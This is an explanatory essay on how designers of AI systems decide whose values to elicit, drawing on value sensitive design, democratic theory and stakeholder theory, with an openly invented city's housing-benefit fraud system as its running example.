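# Choosing representative stakeholders when eliciting values for AI systems

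## What value elicitation is and why the choice of participants matters

Value elicitation means finding out what people think is important in how a system behaves. Designers of AI systems do this through interviews, surveys, ratings or group deliberation, and they use the answers to decide what the system should do when two values conflict, such as speed and safety in a car. The result depends on who answers. Designers who ask only a system's users can build something that serves those users well but harms people they didn't ask.

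The same difficulty arises throughout AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions or values. LaCroix (2026) points out in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that this aim is not well defined until someone specifies whose values count. A system may openly pursue exactly the objective its developers wrote down and still be misaligned for the people it harms.

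### Values, stakeholders and elicitation

*Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* (Friedman, Kahn and Borning) defines a value as what a person or group of people consider important in life. Its examples include friendship, clean air and morning tea. *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods* (Friedman, Hendry and Borning, 2017) keeps most of that definition but adds "a focus on ethics and morality". Privacy is a value under both definitions, but morning tea probably isn't one under the later definition.

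A stakeholder is a person or group with a claim to consideration in the design of a system, although writers dispute which claims qualify. For example, a patient may be a stakeholder in the hospital records system that stores their diagnosis. Stakeholders can also work for the organisation that builds the system. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025), a review of 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, counts engineers, lawyers and managers as stakeholders, along with outsiders such as users, at-risk groups and third-party auditors.

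*Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity* (2025) describes the purpose of value elicitation as identifying the values relevant to stakeholders "that should be reflected in system behaviour". In an example from Friedman and colleagues, an interviewer asks an older person why they dislike a video system that lets relatives keep an eye on their home. The person is willing for the family to know that visitors come, so that they worry less, but not who the visitors are. Asked why again, the person says there might be a new friend, who is none of the family's business. The first answer reveals a tension between two values, the family's reassurance and the older person's control over information, and the second shows what privacy means to this person. A designer could respond with, for instance, a system that reports a visit but hides the visitor's face. Interviewing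 only the relatives would have revealed their worry, but probably not the older person's wish to keep a new friendship private.

In the experience of Friedman and colleagues, asking people directly what privacy means to them works less well than asking indirectly, because people hold many concepts they cannot directly reflect on. Interviewers therefore often use a hypothetical situation or an everyday event. Other researchers asked homeless young people to write short stories about mobile phones and safety, and to mark on a local map the areas they thought were safe or unsafe.

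*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) describes a hierarchy for turning an elicited value into design requirements. Stakeholders first interpret the value as norms, so that privacy might come to mean informed consent, confidentiality and a right to erasure. Designers then turn each norm into a requirement. Informed consent, for example, becomes a rule that the system processes no personal data until the person has opted in. The norms don't follow logically from the value, nor the requirements from the norms. People who agree that privacy matters can disagree about what it requires in practice, so the choice of participants affects how a value is interpreted as well as whether it is listed.

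### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and others have developed since the mid-1990s, is a method for taking account of human values throughout the design of a technology. It divides stakeholders into direct stakeholders, who interact with the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders, who do not but whom its use still affects. Friedman and colleagues give the example of computerised medical records. The designers often considered the direct stakeholders (insurance companies, hospitals, doctors and nurses) but paid too little attention to the privacy of patients, who are indirect stakeholders.

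A person can be both a direct and an indirect stakeholder. An urban planner who uses a simulation to compare transport plans is a direct stakeholder, and is also an indirect one if they live in the area.

An experiment with office windows shows how the distinction can change which values a study considers. Peter Kahn, Friedman and their colleagues compared people working beside a real view of a plaza and fountain, a large screen showing the same view live, or a covered window. They measured heart rate, tracked where people looked, set creative tasks and interviewed each participant for 50 minutes. For these office workers, the values at issue were health, emotional well-being and creativity. But the camera also filmed everyone who crossed the plaza, without their knowledge. So the team surveyed 750 passers-by and interviewed another 30 people there in depth, which added privacy, informed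 consent and physical safety to the values at issue.

More women than men among the passers-by objected to the camera, whether one person or millions would see the pictures. The researchers also asked the office participants and the passers-by some of the same questions. Male passers-by expressed more concern about the display of people's images than men who had sat beside the screen, but women showed no such difference. Which side of the camera the men were on may not explain the whole gap, since people who take part in a laboratory experiment may differ in other ways from people who happen to cross a plaza.

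Value sensitive design combines three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers use reasoning to work out who the stakeholders are, which values the system affects and what those values mean. In an empirical investigation, they study the stakeholders through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments. In a technical investigation, they examine how a technology's properties help or hinder a value, or they build a system that supports that value.

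The three kinds of investigation can come in any order and inform one another. In a project on web cookies, Friedman and others began with the concept of informed consent and derived five criteria for it, including disclosure and voluntariness. They then examined how two leading browsers had changed between 1995 and 1999 and found that both still accepted every cookie by default. When they redesigned a third browser and tested it with users, they learned that people stop paying attention to constant requests for consent, so they added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction. Value elicitation is empirical investigation, but someone has to decide whom to interview before it starts. In the window study, the researchers identified the passers-by as stakeholders by thinking about what the camera would film.

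### Standing, measurement and aggregation

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) separates three decisions that designers face when they want an AI system to follow the values of a group. They must decide who or what belongs to the group (standing), how to obtain each member's values (measurement), and how to combine those values into one result (aggregation). Baum argues that designers cannot avoid moral choices of their own by letting society's views guide the system, because society has no single aggregate view, only many possible ones that depend on these three decisions. Designers cannot leave the decisions to the system either, because a procedure for settling who counts must itself start with somebody's views. Baum compares this to women's suffrage, which at first only men could vote on.

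Baum's example for standing is a self-driving car. Driving faster saves its occupants time, while driving slower saves energy and is better for almost everyone else. Suppose the occupants choose the driving mode and the car learns its default settings from their choices. Then only the occupants have standing. If they tend to choose speed, the car will too, and it will pollute more. Baum cites a study that found a 13% variation in energy efficiency per mile depending on how engineers program such a car, which adds up to a very large difference in energy use across a global fleet.

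A little notation makes the mechanism plain. Let *b* be the benefit of the fast mode to the occupants and *h* the total harm that it does to everyone else, on a common scale. A car that counts only its occupants drives fast whenever *b* is greater than zero. A car that counts everyone and adds up gains and losses drives fast only when *b* is greater than *h*. The two cars behave differently in every case where the benefit is real but smaller than the harm. The learning itself need not go wrong at any point, and data from a million more occupants would only give the first car a more exact estimate of what occupants want. (Baum's example assumes that occupants lean towards speed. Some would not, and how many is a matter for evidence.)

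How values are measured can change the outcome even when standing stays the same. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learns from her driving will speed, whereas one that learns from a questionnaire will save energy, and either method could be said to reveal her true view. Baum also cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses relative to present ones. The measured rates ran from −6%, where the future counts for more than the present, to infinity, where it counts for nothing. Some of that spread came from differences in what was at stake, such as money or health, but much of it appears to come from the method of measurement.

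To illustrate the problem of aggregation, he uses a puzzle that the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Three people rank three options. One prefers A to B to C, another B to C to A, and the last C to A to B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting produces no consistent ranking. Designers can avoid this by counting how strongly people feel, but then they must measure those feelings and compare them between people. The aggregation rule matters most to small groups, who may gain little from having standing if every question is decided by majority vote.

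### How the practice developed

One of the traditions behind present practice gave workers a say in design. In Norway in the early 1970s, the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard joined with the Iron and Metalworkers' Union to give employees more influence over the computer systems entering their workplaces (Kuhn and Winograd, 1996, *Participatory Design*). This work led to participatory design, in which the people who will use a system at work help to design it. Ehn, one of its leading figures, traces it in *Scandinavian Design* to a strong commitment to industrial democracy. The best-known project, UTOPIA, ran from 1981 to 1986. According to *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011), about fifteen people took part, and the unions involved represented some 120,000 printers, typographers and other skilled workers in five Nordic countries. The participants set out to build newspaper technology around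 job skills, quality of work and quality of product, whereas commercial developers usually pursued efficiency. The choice of participants was openly partisan, and newspaper readers had no comparable role.

The word "stakeholder" came from management. Freeman and Reed (1983), in *Stockholders and Stakeholders*, trace it to a 1963 memorandum at the Stanford Research Institute, which applied it to the groups whose support a firm needs to survive. They also give a much wider definition, which covers anyone who can affect the achievement of an organisation's objectives or is affected by it. R. Edward Freeman's 1984 book made the wide definition standard. The motive was strategic, since protest groups may block the plans of a firm that ignores them. Value sensitive design adopted stakeholder analysis in the following decade and put moral weight on those who are affected, so patients matter to the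 design of medical records even if they have no power over the hospital.

To train the first chat models, AI companies paid raters to compare a model's answers and mark the better one. The raters' values could thus influence systems used by millions of people who had no part in choosing the raters. Since 2023 some companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have also consulted members of the public on how their models should behave, but developers have mostly kept the power to choose participants. In *Stakeholder Participation in AI*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners and found that project owners "often, if not always" decided who counted as a stakeholder. In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) analysed 80 research papers and found that most projects consulted stakeholders on particular settings but did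 not let them make the main design decisions. These projects described themselves as participatory, so AI development in general probably involves stakeholders less.

### An invented city

Suppose a hypothetical city of 500,000 adults plans to use an AI system to select housing benefit applications for fraud checks. Friedman and colleagues repeat an older thought experiment about a similar program, which looks for fraud in unemployment benefit claims by asking applicants many personal questions and comparing their answers. The program might be easy to use, but some people would still find it an unacceptable invasion of privacy.

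| Group | Number | Share of adults | Relation to the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | 200 | 0.04% | Direct: they act on its output |
| Claimants | 40,000 | 8% | Indirect: it selects their applications |
| Claimants with little command of the city's main language | 5,000 | 1% | Indirect, and included in the row above |
| Adults who do not claim | 460,000 | 92% | Mostly indirect: they pay for the benefit and may need it one day |

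Claimants are indirect stakeholders in this system, roughly as patients are in a medical records system. They never operate it, but it can delay their rent payments. If the city also had them apply through an online form that was part of the system, they would be direct stakeholders too.

If the city gives standing only to the caseworkers and the system learns from the files they choose to check, it may learn to prioritize cases that are quick to close, much as the car learned to prioritize speed. Claimants might care more about being paid while a check is under way, or about not being treated as suspects. Giving every adult a vote would include claimants, but non-claimants would outnumber them by more than eleven to one. Even with standing, the 5,000 claimants who know little of the main language could go unheard, because a questionnaire in that language would record very little of what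 they value.

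## Deciding who has a claim to be asked

The housing benefit system in the invented city affects people other than caseworkers and claimants. A landlord may wait longer for rent, and a councillor may have to defend the system to voters. The city can't give all of them the same part in designing the system, so it needs a rule for deciding who has a claim to be asked. Democratic theorists have long argued over who should have the right to vote, and management scholars over which groups a company should attend to. Designers of AI systems can borrow from both debates.

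### Everyone affected

Under the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a right to take part in making it. Value sensitive design uses a similar rule to identify stakeholders, so the passers-by in the window study had a claim to a say about the camera.

The meaning of "affects" is less clear. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether the principle covers people whom a decision actually affects, probably affects or possibly affects, and whether every interest counts or only especially significant ones. The political philosopher Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, showed that counting only actual effects leads to a paradox. Suppose the city must choose between two ways of selecting applications for checks. One would delay payments only to self-employed claimants, and the other only to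 claimants who have recently moved. If only people the decision actually affects may take part, the city can't know whom to ask until it has decided. If it then chooses the first method, only the self-employed had a right to take part, although the recent movers had just as much at stake.

Goodin's solution is to count possible decisions as well. His version of the principle, restated in *Democratically Binding* (Goodin, 2011), covers everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect. That leaves out hardly anyone. As Lagerspetz (2015) explains in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, money or time that goes to one purpose could have gone to another, so people all over the world have a potential interest in every decision. Goodin accepts this and would in principle give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in the world".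 If that is impractical, he says, we should look for the arrangement that comes closest.

Lagerspetz agrees that Goodin's reading is the only coherent one, but thinks it makes the principle useless for its original purpose. People wanted a way to draw boundaries between groups, and on this reading the ideal has no boundaries. A rule that includes eight billion people doesn't help a designer with time for 60 interviews decide whom to ask. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a narrower version for states, which counts everyone affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions the state has the legal authority and capacity to take. In the city's case, this version would probably include landlords, because the checks could foreseeably delay their rent. It would leave out people abroad whom the same money might have helped, if the city has no authority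 to spend it on them.

Goodin also argues that including too many people does no harm. If people vote purely on their interests, those with nothing at stake will vote at random and their votes will cancel out. Lagerspetz replies with the case of a decision that affects 1,000 people but on which 1,000,000 unaffected people may also vote. In real life, he says, many of the million will vote from prejudice, trivial interests or a wish to control how others live.

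A short calculation supports Lagerspetz. If a million unaffected people each vote by tossing a coin, the gap between the two sides will typically be about 1,000 votes (one standard deviation). If the 1,000 affected people all vote the same way, they will still lose about 16% of the time. Real voters also lean to one side. If 50.1% of the million oppose the affected group, their majority is 2,000 votes, and the affected group loses even if it is unanimous. Goodin's argument holds if the unaffected people don't vote, but it's unsafe to assume they won't.

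Another objection is that the principle gives no reason to treat participants equally. Lagerspetz argues that if people have a right to take part because they have an interest at stake, it isn't obvious that those with very different stakes should have equal rights. For example, a claimant who could lose a home and a taxpayer who could save a small sum are both affected, but the claimant has much more at stake.

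Saunders (2012), in *Defining the demos*, rejects the whole approach. He sees democracy as a way for people to act together, not as a way to protect everyone with an interest. Outsiders need protection, but they can get it from limits on what the group may do to them, much as the law limits what one person may do to another. In the self-driving car example, the occupants could choose the driving mode while a legal limit on emissions protected everyone else. Designers would then not have to consult the whole world about each car. But someone would still have to decide which harms the limit covers, and the outsiders would presumably want a say.

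### Everyone subject to the system's decisions

The all-subjected principle gives a say to everyone who must obey a decision. Lagerspetz finds it in the words of Olympe de Gouges, who argued during the French Revolution that if women could go to the scaffold, they should also be able to enter the legislature. Under this principle, a person's claim depends on a legal relationship rather than a chain of causes. That makes the list of people to ask shorter and easier to draw up in advance, since a government knows who must obey its laws.

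For an AI system, the nearest equivalent is everyone whose rights or duties the system's output can change. The city's claimants qualify because the system can subject them to a fraud check, but their landlords don't, even if the rent arrives late as a result. But the rule also leaves out people with strong claims, such as those who breathe a fast car's exhaust or a child who lives in a claimant's home. It can leave out almost everyone if the makers describe their system as advice, because they may then say that claimants are subject to the caseworker who reads the output, not to the system, even if the caseworker always follows it.

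Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, set out what they consider the most credible account of being subject to a law and find that it still has serious difficulties. They suggest treating people subject to a decision as one group among those it affects. In design, being subject to a decision would then add weight to someone's claim to be asked, but would not be required for having a claim.

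### A tool that predicts reoffending

*Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work* (Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues, 2026) tests the definition of a stakeholder in value sensitive design by applying it to imagined people. The example is a hypothetical tool that judges use in sentencing to estimate how likely a convicted defendant is to reoffend. Real courts have used such tools, and a 2016 audit of one, COMPAS, found that its predictions of future crime differed along racial lines.

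Ajmani and colleagues reduce the definition to two premises about a person *P* and the tool *T*:

1. *P* is a stakeholder if and only if *P* interacts with *T* or *T* affects *P*.
2. Designers should value *P*'s perspective if and only if *P* is a stakeholder.

In the first case, *P* is a judge. The judge uses the tool and is therefore a stakeholder whose perspective designers should value, as most people would expect.

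In the next case, *P* owns a for-profit prison. If the tool overestimates the risk of reoffending, courts may send more people to prison and the owner will earn more. The tool affects him, so he too is a stakeholder, and by the second premise designers should value his perspective. Ajmani and colleagues consider this absurd, because putting profit first has caused great harm in prisons. They object that the definition gives designers no grounds for leaving the owner out, though they don't expect real designers to start inviting prison owners.

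In the next case, *P* is a legislator who makes policy about such tools but never uses one. Ajmani and colleagues say that the tool is unlikely to affect legislators meaningfully, so the definition excludes them. One could argue that the tool affects legislators through the voters they depend on, though this would not cover a legislator with a seat for life. One could also argue that any legislator might be convicted of a crime one day, but so might anyone else, and this argument would give a corrupt legislator a stronger claim than an honest one.

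A thought experiment about a "divine alien legislator" avoids these complications. The people of Earth have legitimately elected the legislator to make policy for them, but it lives light-years away and doesn't care what happens there. No tool on Earth can affect it, so it is not a stakeholder under the definition. Yet many people would think designers should consider the view of a legitimately elected lawmaker.

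Ajmani and colleagues then replace the first premise with a legitimacy test. A person is a legitimate stakeholder if and only if they are owed a moral or contractual obligation. (They attach the obligation to the tool, but only people and organisations can owe anything, so it must belong to the tool's makers or the courts that use it.) The prison owner no longer qualifies, because the makers owe him nothing beyond what they owe everyone, such as respect for basic human rights, and he isn't a client who pays for the tool. The alien now qualifies, because voters legitimately chose it to make policy on matters that include the tool.

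### Whether the obligation test works

Ajmani and colleagues exclude the prison owner on the premise that nobody owes him a relevant obligation, which they take as given. Suppose he replied that the state has a contract with his prison and owes him fair notice of anything that will change the number of prisoners. The test could not settle this dispute, because it can be applied only once we know who owes what to whom. He would even regain his claim to be asked if he helped pay for the tool, because he would then have a contract, though his interest in a larger prison population would not have changed.

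Ajmani and colleagues infer that the alien is a legitimate stakeholder from the fact that voters legitimately elected it. This follows only with another premise, for example that the makers of a tool have an obligation to anyone whom voters have legitimately chosen to regulate it. That premise is plausible, but the obligation looks like one to obey the alien's laws, and perhaps one that the makers owe to the voters. A legislator can have authority over a system without being a person whose values designers need to elicit. Premise 2 also claims more than value sensitive design needs, because designers can consult lawmakers, engineers or historians without calling them stakeholders.

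Defendants are an even harder case for the test. Surely the makers owe them something, such as not contributing to unjust imprisonment. But this sounds like one of the basic duties owed to everyone, which Ajmani and colleagues treated as insufficient in the owner's case. One could answer that the makers have a special duty to defendants because the tool can deprive them of their freedom. That seems right to most people, but it bases the obligation on how the tool affects defendants, so the test reverts to the all-affected principle with a restriction on which effects count.

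In *Some Key Questions About Stakeholder Theory*, Phillips (2004) gives an independent account of where obligations come from. An organisation incurs obligations of fairness to a group when it voluntarily accepts benefits from that group. Such groups typically include employees, customers, suppliers, investors and local communities. This account avoids the circle, but it suits a business better than a court. A company that sells the tool accepts money from courts, work from its staff and perhaps a benefit from past defendants whose records it uses as data, but it has accepted nothing from a person who appears in court for the first time tomorrow. Phillips presents his account as a minimum, so other obligations could cover that person, but the account doesn't specify them.

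The obligation test still improves on asking only who is affected, because it requires a moral reason. Someone who would earn more if the tool made mistakes is affected by it, but that is a poor reason to consult them. The test doesn't supply the reasons, so a designer who uses it should write down each supposed obligation and where it comes from, so that others can challenge it.

### Hearing a view and following it

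Much of the absurdity in the prison owner's case depends on what "value" means. Designers might value his perspective by listening to him, by counting his preferences alongside everyone else's, or by doing what he wants. Listening to him is not absurd, because he may know how sentencing affects overcrowding, and designers can use that information without treating his profits as a reason for anything. Standing, in Baum's sense, means that a person's values enter into the result, which is more than being heard. But standing alone does not give anyone a right to have their view followed, since two stakeholders who disagreed would then both have to get their way.

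Phillips similarly thinks that stakeholders who want a voice in decisions should have one, but that those who contribute more to the organisation should have more say. This may be fair among business partners, but in a benefits office it would favour large taxpayers over claimants, who have the most to lose.

The objection of Ajmani and colleagues still partly applies when designers only listen, because interviews take time and a wealthy owner may be more persuasive than a defendant. But giving one group too much standing can produce a harmful system, which is worse than the afternoon usually lost by hearing one person too many. It therefore makes sense to use a broad rule to decide whom to hear, such as whether the system will foreseeably affect them, and to require a stated moral reason before counting a group's preferences in the result.

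### Power, legitimacy and urgency

Ajmani and colleagues also draw on *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997), a management research paper that sorts a company's stakeholders by three attributes: power, legitimacy and urgency. Power is the ability to impose one's will on the company through force, money or symbols such as prestige. Legitimacy is a general perception that a person's or group's actions are proper by a society's norms. A claim is urgent if it is important to the people who make it and they find delay unacceptable. The possible combinations of these attributes give seven classes of stakeholder, and a group with none of the attributes is not a stakeholder.

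| Class | Power | Legitimacy | Urgency | Example from Mitchell and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dormant | Yes | No | No | Dismissed employees who could still sue |
| Discretionary | No | Yes | No | A soup kitchen that receives donations |
| Demanding | No | No | Yes | A lone picketer who blames a chemical firm for the end of the world |
| Dominant | Yes | Yes | No | Major creditors with a representative on the board |
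| Dependent | No | Yes | Yes | Local residents after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill |
| Dangerous | Yes | No | Yes | Employees who sabotage products |
| Definitive | Yes | Yes | Yes | Shareholders who forced out managers when share prices fell |

Mitchell and colleagues predict that managers will pay little attention to groups with one attribute, moderate attention to those with two and most attention to those with all three. They compare groups with only urgency to "mosquitoes buzzing in the ears" of managers. This part of the theory is descriptive, and they say explicitly that they are not arguing for what managers should do. They also want managers to identify dangerous groups without acknowledging their claims as legitimate, which is another reason not to confuse noticing people with giving them standing.

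A designer who used the scheme to decide who has a claim to be asked would therefore copy the habits it describes. After the *Exxon Valdez* spill, residents had legitimate and urgent claims but no power to enforce them, so they depended on the state government and the courts to act for them. Benefit claimants are in much the same position. People can also be unaware that their own claim is urgent. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of people who don't know that a nuclear plant near their homes is about to melt down. Similarly, a claimant who doesn't know that software selected their application is unlikely to complain about the software.

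Mitchell and colleagues define legitimacy by what a society accepts as proper, whereas the obligation test, from Ajmani and colleagues, defines it by what someone is owed. The two definitions can conflict. Mitchell and colleagues write that under apartheid the African National Congress had an urgent claim but not a legitimate one, given South Africa's ruling culture and government. Its moral claim did not depend on that government's opinion. In a city where many people regard benefit claimants as cheats, a test of social acceptance could deny claimants standing because of the same distrust that makes them need it.

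The scheme is more useful as a warning, because designers can use it to predict which groups will get attention anyway and then focus their effort on the others.

### Priority for marginalised groups

Some researchers would give priority to marginalised people. Ajmani and colleagues take this rule from critical race theory, which studies how race and racism are built into laws and institutions. They imagine a previously convicted person from a minority racial group, whose sentence may depend on the tool. Both this person and the prison owner are stakeholders under the definition in value sensitive design, which doesn't establish whose view should come first if they disagree. Under the added rule, the convicted person's view takes priority.

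This rule ranks people, so another rule is needed to determine who is in the group. Like the obligation test, it depends on a premise that opponents may reject, in this case that designers ought to put marginalised people first. Ajmani and colleagues present making the premise explicit as an advantage, because readers can see which moral theory the conclusion depends on.

Designers also have a practical reason to give marginalised groups priority, one that doesn't depend on critical race theory. Groups with little power are less likely to be noticed or consulted, so a designer who makes no special effort will probably learn least about them. Giving them priority in interviews corrects this. Giving their preferences priority in every decision is harder to justify. Members of a marginalised group may disagree, as when a defendant and the victim of the crime come from the same neighbourhood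 and want different things from the tool. Designers would then need another reason to choose between them. They would also have to decide who counts as marginalised, which is also disputed.

### The regress

A vote can't settle who belongs to the group, though it may seem fairer, because someone must first decide who can vote. Holding another vote to decide that raises the same question again, and so on without end. The underlying difficulty, which philosophers call the boundary problem, is that a democratic procedure can't create the group it needs in order to begin.

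Baum applies this to AI. One proposal he criticizes is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that a very powerful AI should work out what people would want under ideal conditions, for example if they were as intelligent as the AI, and act on that. Yudkowsky says the process should start from the volition of humankind, which already answers the question of standing, since it leaves out animals, for instance. Baum therefore warns that designers can't "let the AI figure it out", because even if the process reconsiders standing later, how it does so will depend on how they set it up.

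Designers can also decide who has standing without realising it. Microsoft built its chatbot Tay to learn from the Twitter users who interacted with it, which in Baum's terms gave those users standing. They quickly taught it to be obscene. Excluding people who behave badly would require a definition of bad behaviour, and Baum points out that ideas of madness and mental illness have changed greatly over time.

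One way to stop the regress is to choose the group by argument instead of by vote. People may still disagree, but they can assess an argument without first holding an election. The other rules above work this way, as does the all-affected principle, which Goodin contrasts with accepting whatever group history has produced. On the latter view, he says, campaigners for women's suffrage could not have appealed to democracy, because the existing all-male electorate would have been as democratic as any other. An AI company that consults only its present users similarly assumes that the group it already has is the right one to ask.

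Another reply is to treat the first boundary as provisional and let the group revise it. All-male electorates eventually voted to include women. But a group can also approve its own boundary for bad reasons. If the city starts with its 200 caseworkers, they may decide that only people who operate the system understand it well enough to be consulted, whereas all 500,000 adults may decide that everyone should have a say. Each group would confirm its own boundary, so the confirmation can't show which boundary is right. Revision works best when the starting group is broad or when outsiders can put pressure on it.

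Designers can also let excluded people appeal. For example, a landlord could write to the city to explain why the system affects him and ask for a hearing. A good reason would be enough, even without majority support. Someone outside the original group should judge the appeal, because its members may want to protect their own influence. The city must also tell people that the system exists, or those with the best grounds for appeal may never appeal.

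None of these replies refutes Baum, because somebody still has to draw the first boundary, decide when to revise it and appoint the people who hear appeals. But an early mistake does less damage if it can be corrected, and others can find it more easily if designers publish their reasons for the first boundary.

### Why ask affected people rather than experts

Designers could avoid these difficulties by asking moral philosophers or other experts what a system should do. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, examine the reasons for asking affected people instead. (This is Kevin Baum, not the Seth Baum who wrote about standing.)

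One reason to ask people is that they often know best what is good for them. Experts may have biases that disadvantage some groups, and members of those groups are unlikely to do the same to themselves. Ajmani and colleagues cite a study in which including parents in the design of a child-welfare algorithm gave a fuller understanding of its possible shortcomings. They add that thought experiments can't replace such work, because researchers learn nothing about what people think by imagining what they would say. The main counterargument is that people sometimes appear to vote against their own interests. This is a stronger objection to deciding everything by vote than to asking people what happens to them.

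Another argument appeals to the wisdom of crowds. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters choose independently between a right and a wrong option, and each is more likely than not to be right, a larger group is more likely to reach the right answer by majority. With 101 voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 60% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. Voters also influence one another, so their judgments aren't fully independent, and the same theorem could support consulting a panel of experts instead. Both Baums notice the deeper problem that the argument needs a standard of correctness independent of what the crowd thinks, while many people favour consulting the public precisely because they doubt that such a standard is available.

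The argument from coercion starts from the fact that an AI system can restrict what people do according to values they don't share. Steingrüber and Baum give the example of an assistant that refuses to buy meat. If we knew for certain which values were correct, we could use them to justify the restriction. Since reasonable people disagree, the hope is that giving everyone affected a say can justify it instead, even if that doesn't lead to better results.

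Steingrüber and Baum find this argument promising but see several gaps in it. A refusal is coercive only if people can't easily go elsewhere. Someone whose assistant won't buy meat can use another assistant or go to the shop, so experts could avoid coercion by making sure people can choose among differently aligned systems. A consultation must also have rules, such as one vote each, which some participants may reasonably reject. And people who disagree deeply may agree only on principles too vague to guide a system.

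The argument is much stronger for the city than for an AI assistant. A claimant can't take an application to a rival benefits office, so the system's values apply to claimants whether or not they accept those values. Experts are still useful for explaining what the law permits or how often a method leads to innocent people being accused. Steingrüber and Baum favour a mixture of expert judgement and public participation, at least for some uses. Designers sometimes leave the moral questions to the public just to avoid them, a motive Seth Baum calls abstention, but they still have to decide who counts as the public.

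### The rules applied to the city

The table shows whom each rule would include for the city's housing benefit system. It adds landlords, who have a financial interest as the prison owner does, and elected councillors, who resemble the legislator.

| Rule | Caseworkers | Claimants | Landlords | Other adults | Councillors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone affected | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, mostly slightly | Yes, as residents |
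| Everyone subject to its decisions | Only if they must follow its output | Yes | No | Not unless they claim | Not unless they claim |
| Moral or contractual obligation | Yes, as employees | Yes, if the law entitles them to the benefit | Only if the city owes them something specific | Arguable, as taxpayers | Yes, if election creates an obligation |
| Power, legitimacy or urgency | Yes: power and legitimacy | Yes: urgency, and legitimacy if others accept their claim | Yes: urgency if rent is late | Yes: power as voters | Yes: power and legitimacy |
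| Priority for marginalised groups | No priority | Priority, above all for those who know little of the main language | No priority | Only for marginalised groups among them | No priority |

Claimants qualify under every rule, so the city can include them without settling which rule is correct. The rules differ most on landlords and other adults. The city could hear both groups, since late rent may lead to evictions and taxpayers have a fair interest in preventing fraud.

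Deciding whether to give every adult an equal vote is harder. If every adult voted, unanimous claimants would still lose whenever more than about 54.3% of the other voters opposed them. Most of these other voters would have little at stake. A city that gave every adult an equal vote could therefore satisfy the all-affected principle and still leave claimants with almost no control over a system that can stop their rent.

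## Turning that rule into a list of groups

Suppose the city adopts the broad rule and decides to hear everyone its housing benefit system will foreseeably affect. To invite them, it needs a list of groups. Making this list is called stakeholder mapping. Designers who write down whoever comes to mind will probably list the people they already deal with, so it's safer to trace what the system does and list the groups it affects.

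### From the data to the late rent

The city can trace what goes into the system, what the system decides and what happens afterwards, and name the people at each point.

| Point | What happens | People there |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The system learns from old case files | Past claimants; the caseworkers who wrote the files |
| Decision | The system selects an application for a check | Claimants; caseworkers; the software supplier |
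| First effects | Rent arrives late during the check | Landlords; children and others in the claimant's home |
| Later effects | The claimant appeals, borrows money or moves out | Advice centres; relatives; appeal staff |

The next step is to ask these people who else is affected. *Navigating the Generosity of Medicines (Gen-MED)*, a study of medicine donations in Japan, began its list of stakeholders with an internet search in English. Japanese colleagues who knew the country's disaster medicine system then corrected the list, and survey participants could add anyone still missing. Because people name people they know, this method may miss those with few contacts.

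Designers therefore also need to search for stakeholders by characteristics such as place, language and disability. In *Consultative engagement of stakeholders toward a roadmap for African language technologies*, Siminyu, Abbott and colleagues (2023) asked who would develop the technology, who would use it, who would not, whom it might affect decades later, and whom they were likely to overlook. To find the non-users, they considered seven possible barriers: income, internet access, literacy, digital skills, hearing, eyesight and language. They identified groups such as refugees, prisoners and speakers of languages with no established writing system. Asking whom they were likely to overlook also helped them see that, because they all worked in English, they had to make a point of including French-speaking and Portuguese-speaking Africans.

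But they reported results only for the groups likely to develop the technology and left the other groups on the list, including speakers of unwritten languages, for future work.

Comparing the list with the people taking part can reveal which groups are missing. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024) describes a project in rural Togo in which researchers listed the people whose expertise they already had and noticed that none of them lived there.

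The city should also record which groups it left off the list and why. It can leave a group off because the effect on them is tiny, but not because it doesn't know how to reach them. That is a recruitment problem.

### Ulrich's boundary questions

In the 1980s the social scientist Werner Ulrich developed critical systems heuristics, a set of 12 questions that bring out assumptions about what and whom a plan takes into account. *Assessing assumptions about boundaries with critical systems heuristics* (Ulrich, 2022) puts three questions under each of four headings: motivation (such as whose interests the plan serves), power (who controls it), knowledge (whose expertise counts) and legitimacy. Each question has two forms, one about what is the case and one about what ought to be. For example, the city's experts may now be data scientists, but they ought to include claimants who know why honest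 applications contain mistakes.

The first nine questions in *Critical Systems Heuristics* (Ulrich and Reynolds, 2020) concern people involved in the system, and the last three concern people it affects but does not involve. The tenth question is who acts as a witness for this second group, meaning who argues the case of those who can't speak for themselves. Ulrich includes future generations and non-human nature among them. In the city, the answer to "who is the witness?" might be "nobody", and the answer to "who ought to be?" might be "a tenants' association". The question helps designers list groups because they can't name a witness without first saying whom the witness speaks for.

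Ulrich and Reynolds used the questions in the North Rupununi district of Guyana, where land-use projects affected the indigenous Makushi people without directly involving them. Planners there had mostly relied on scientific and technical expertise, and the project explored how to include wider interests.

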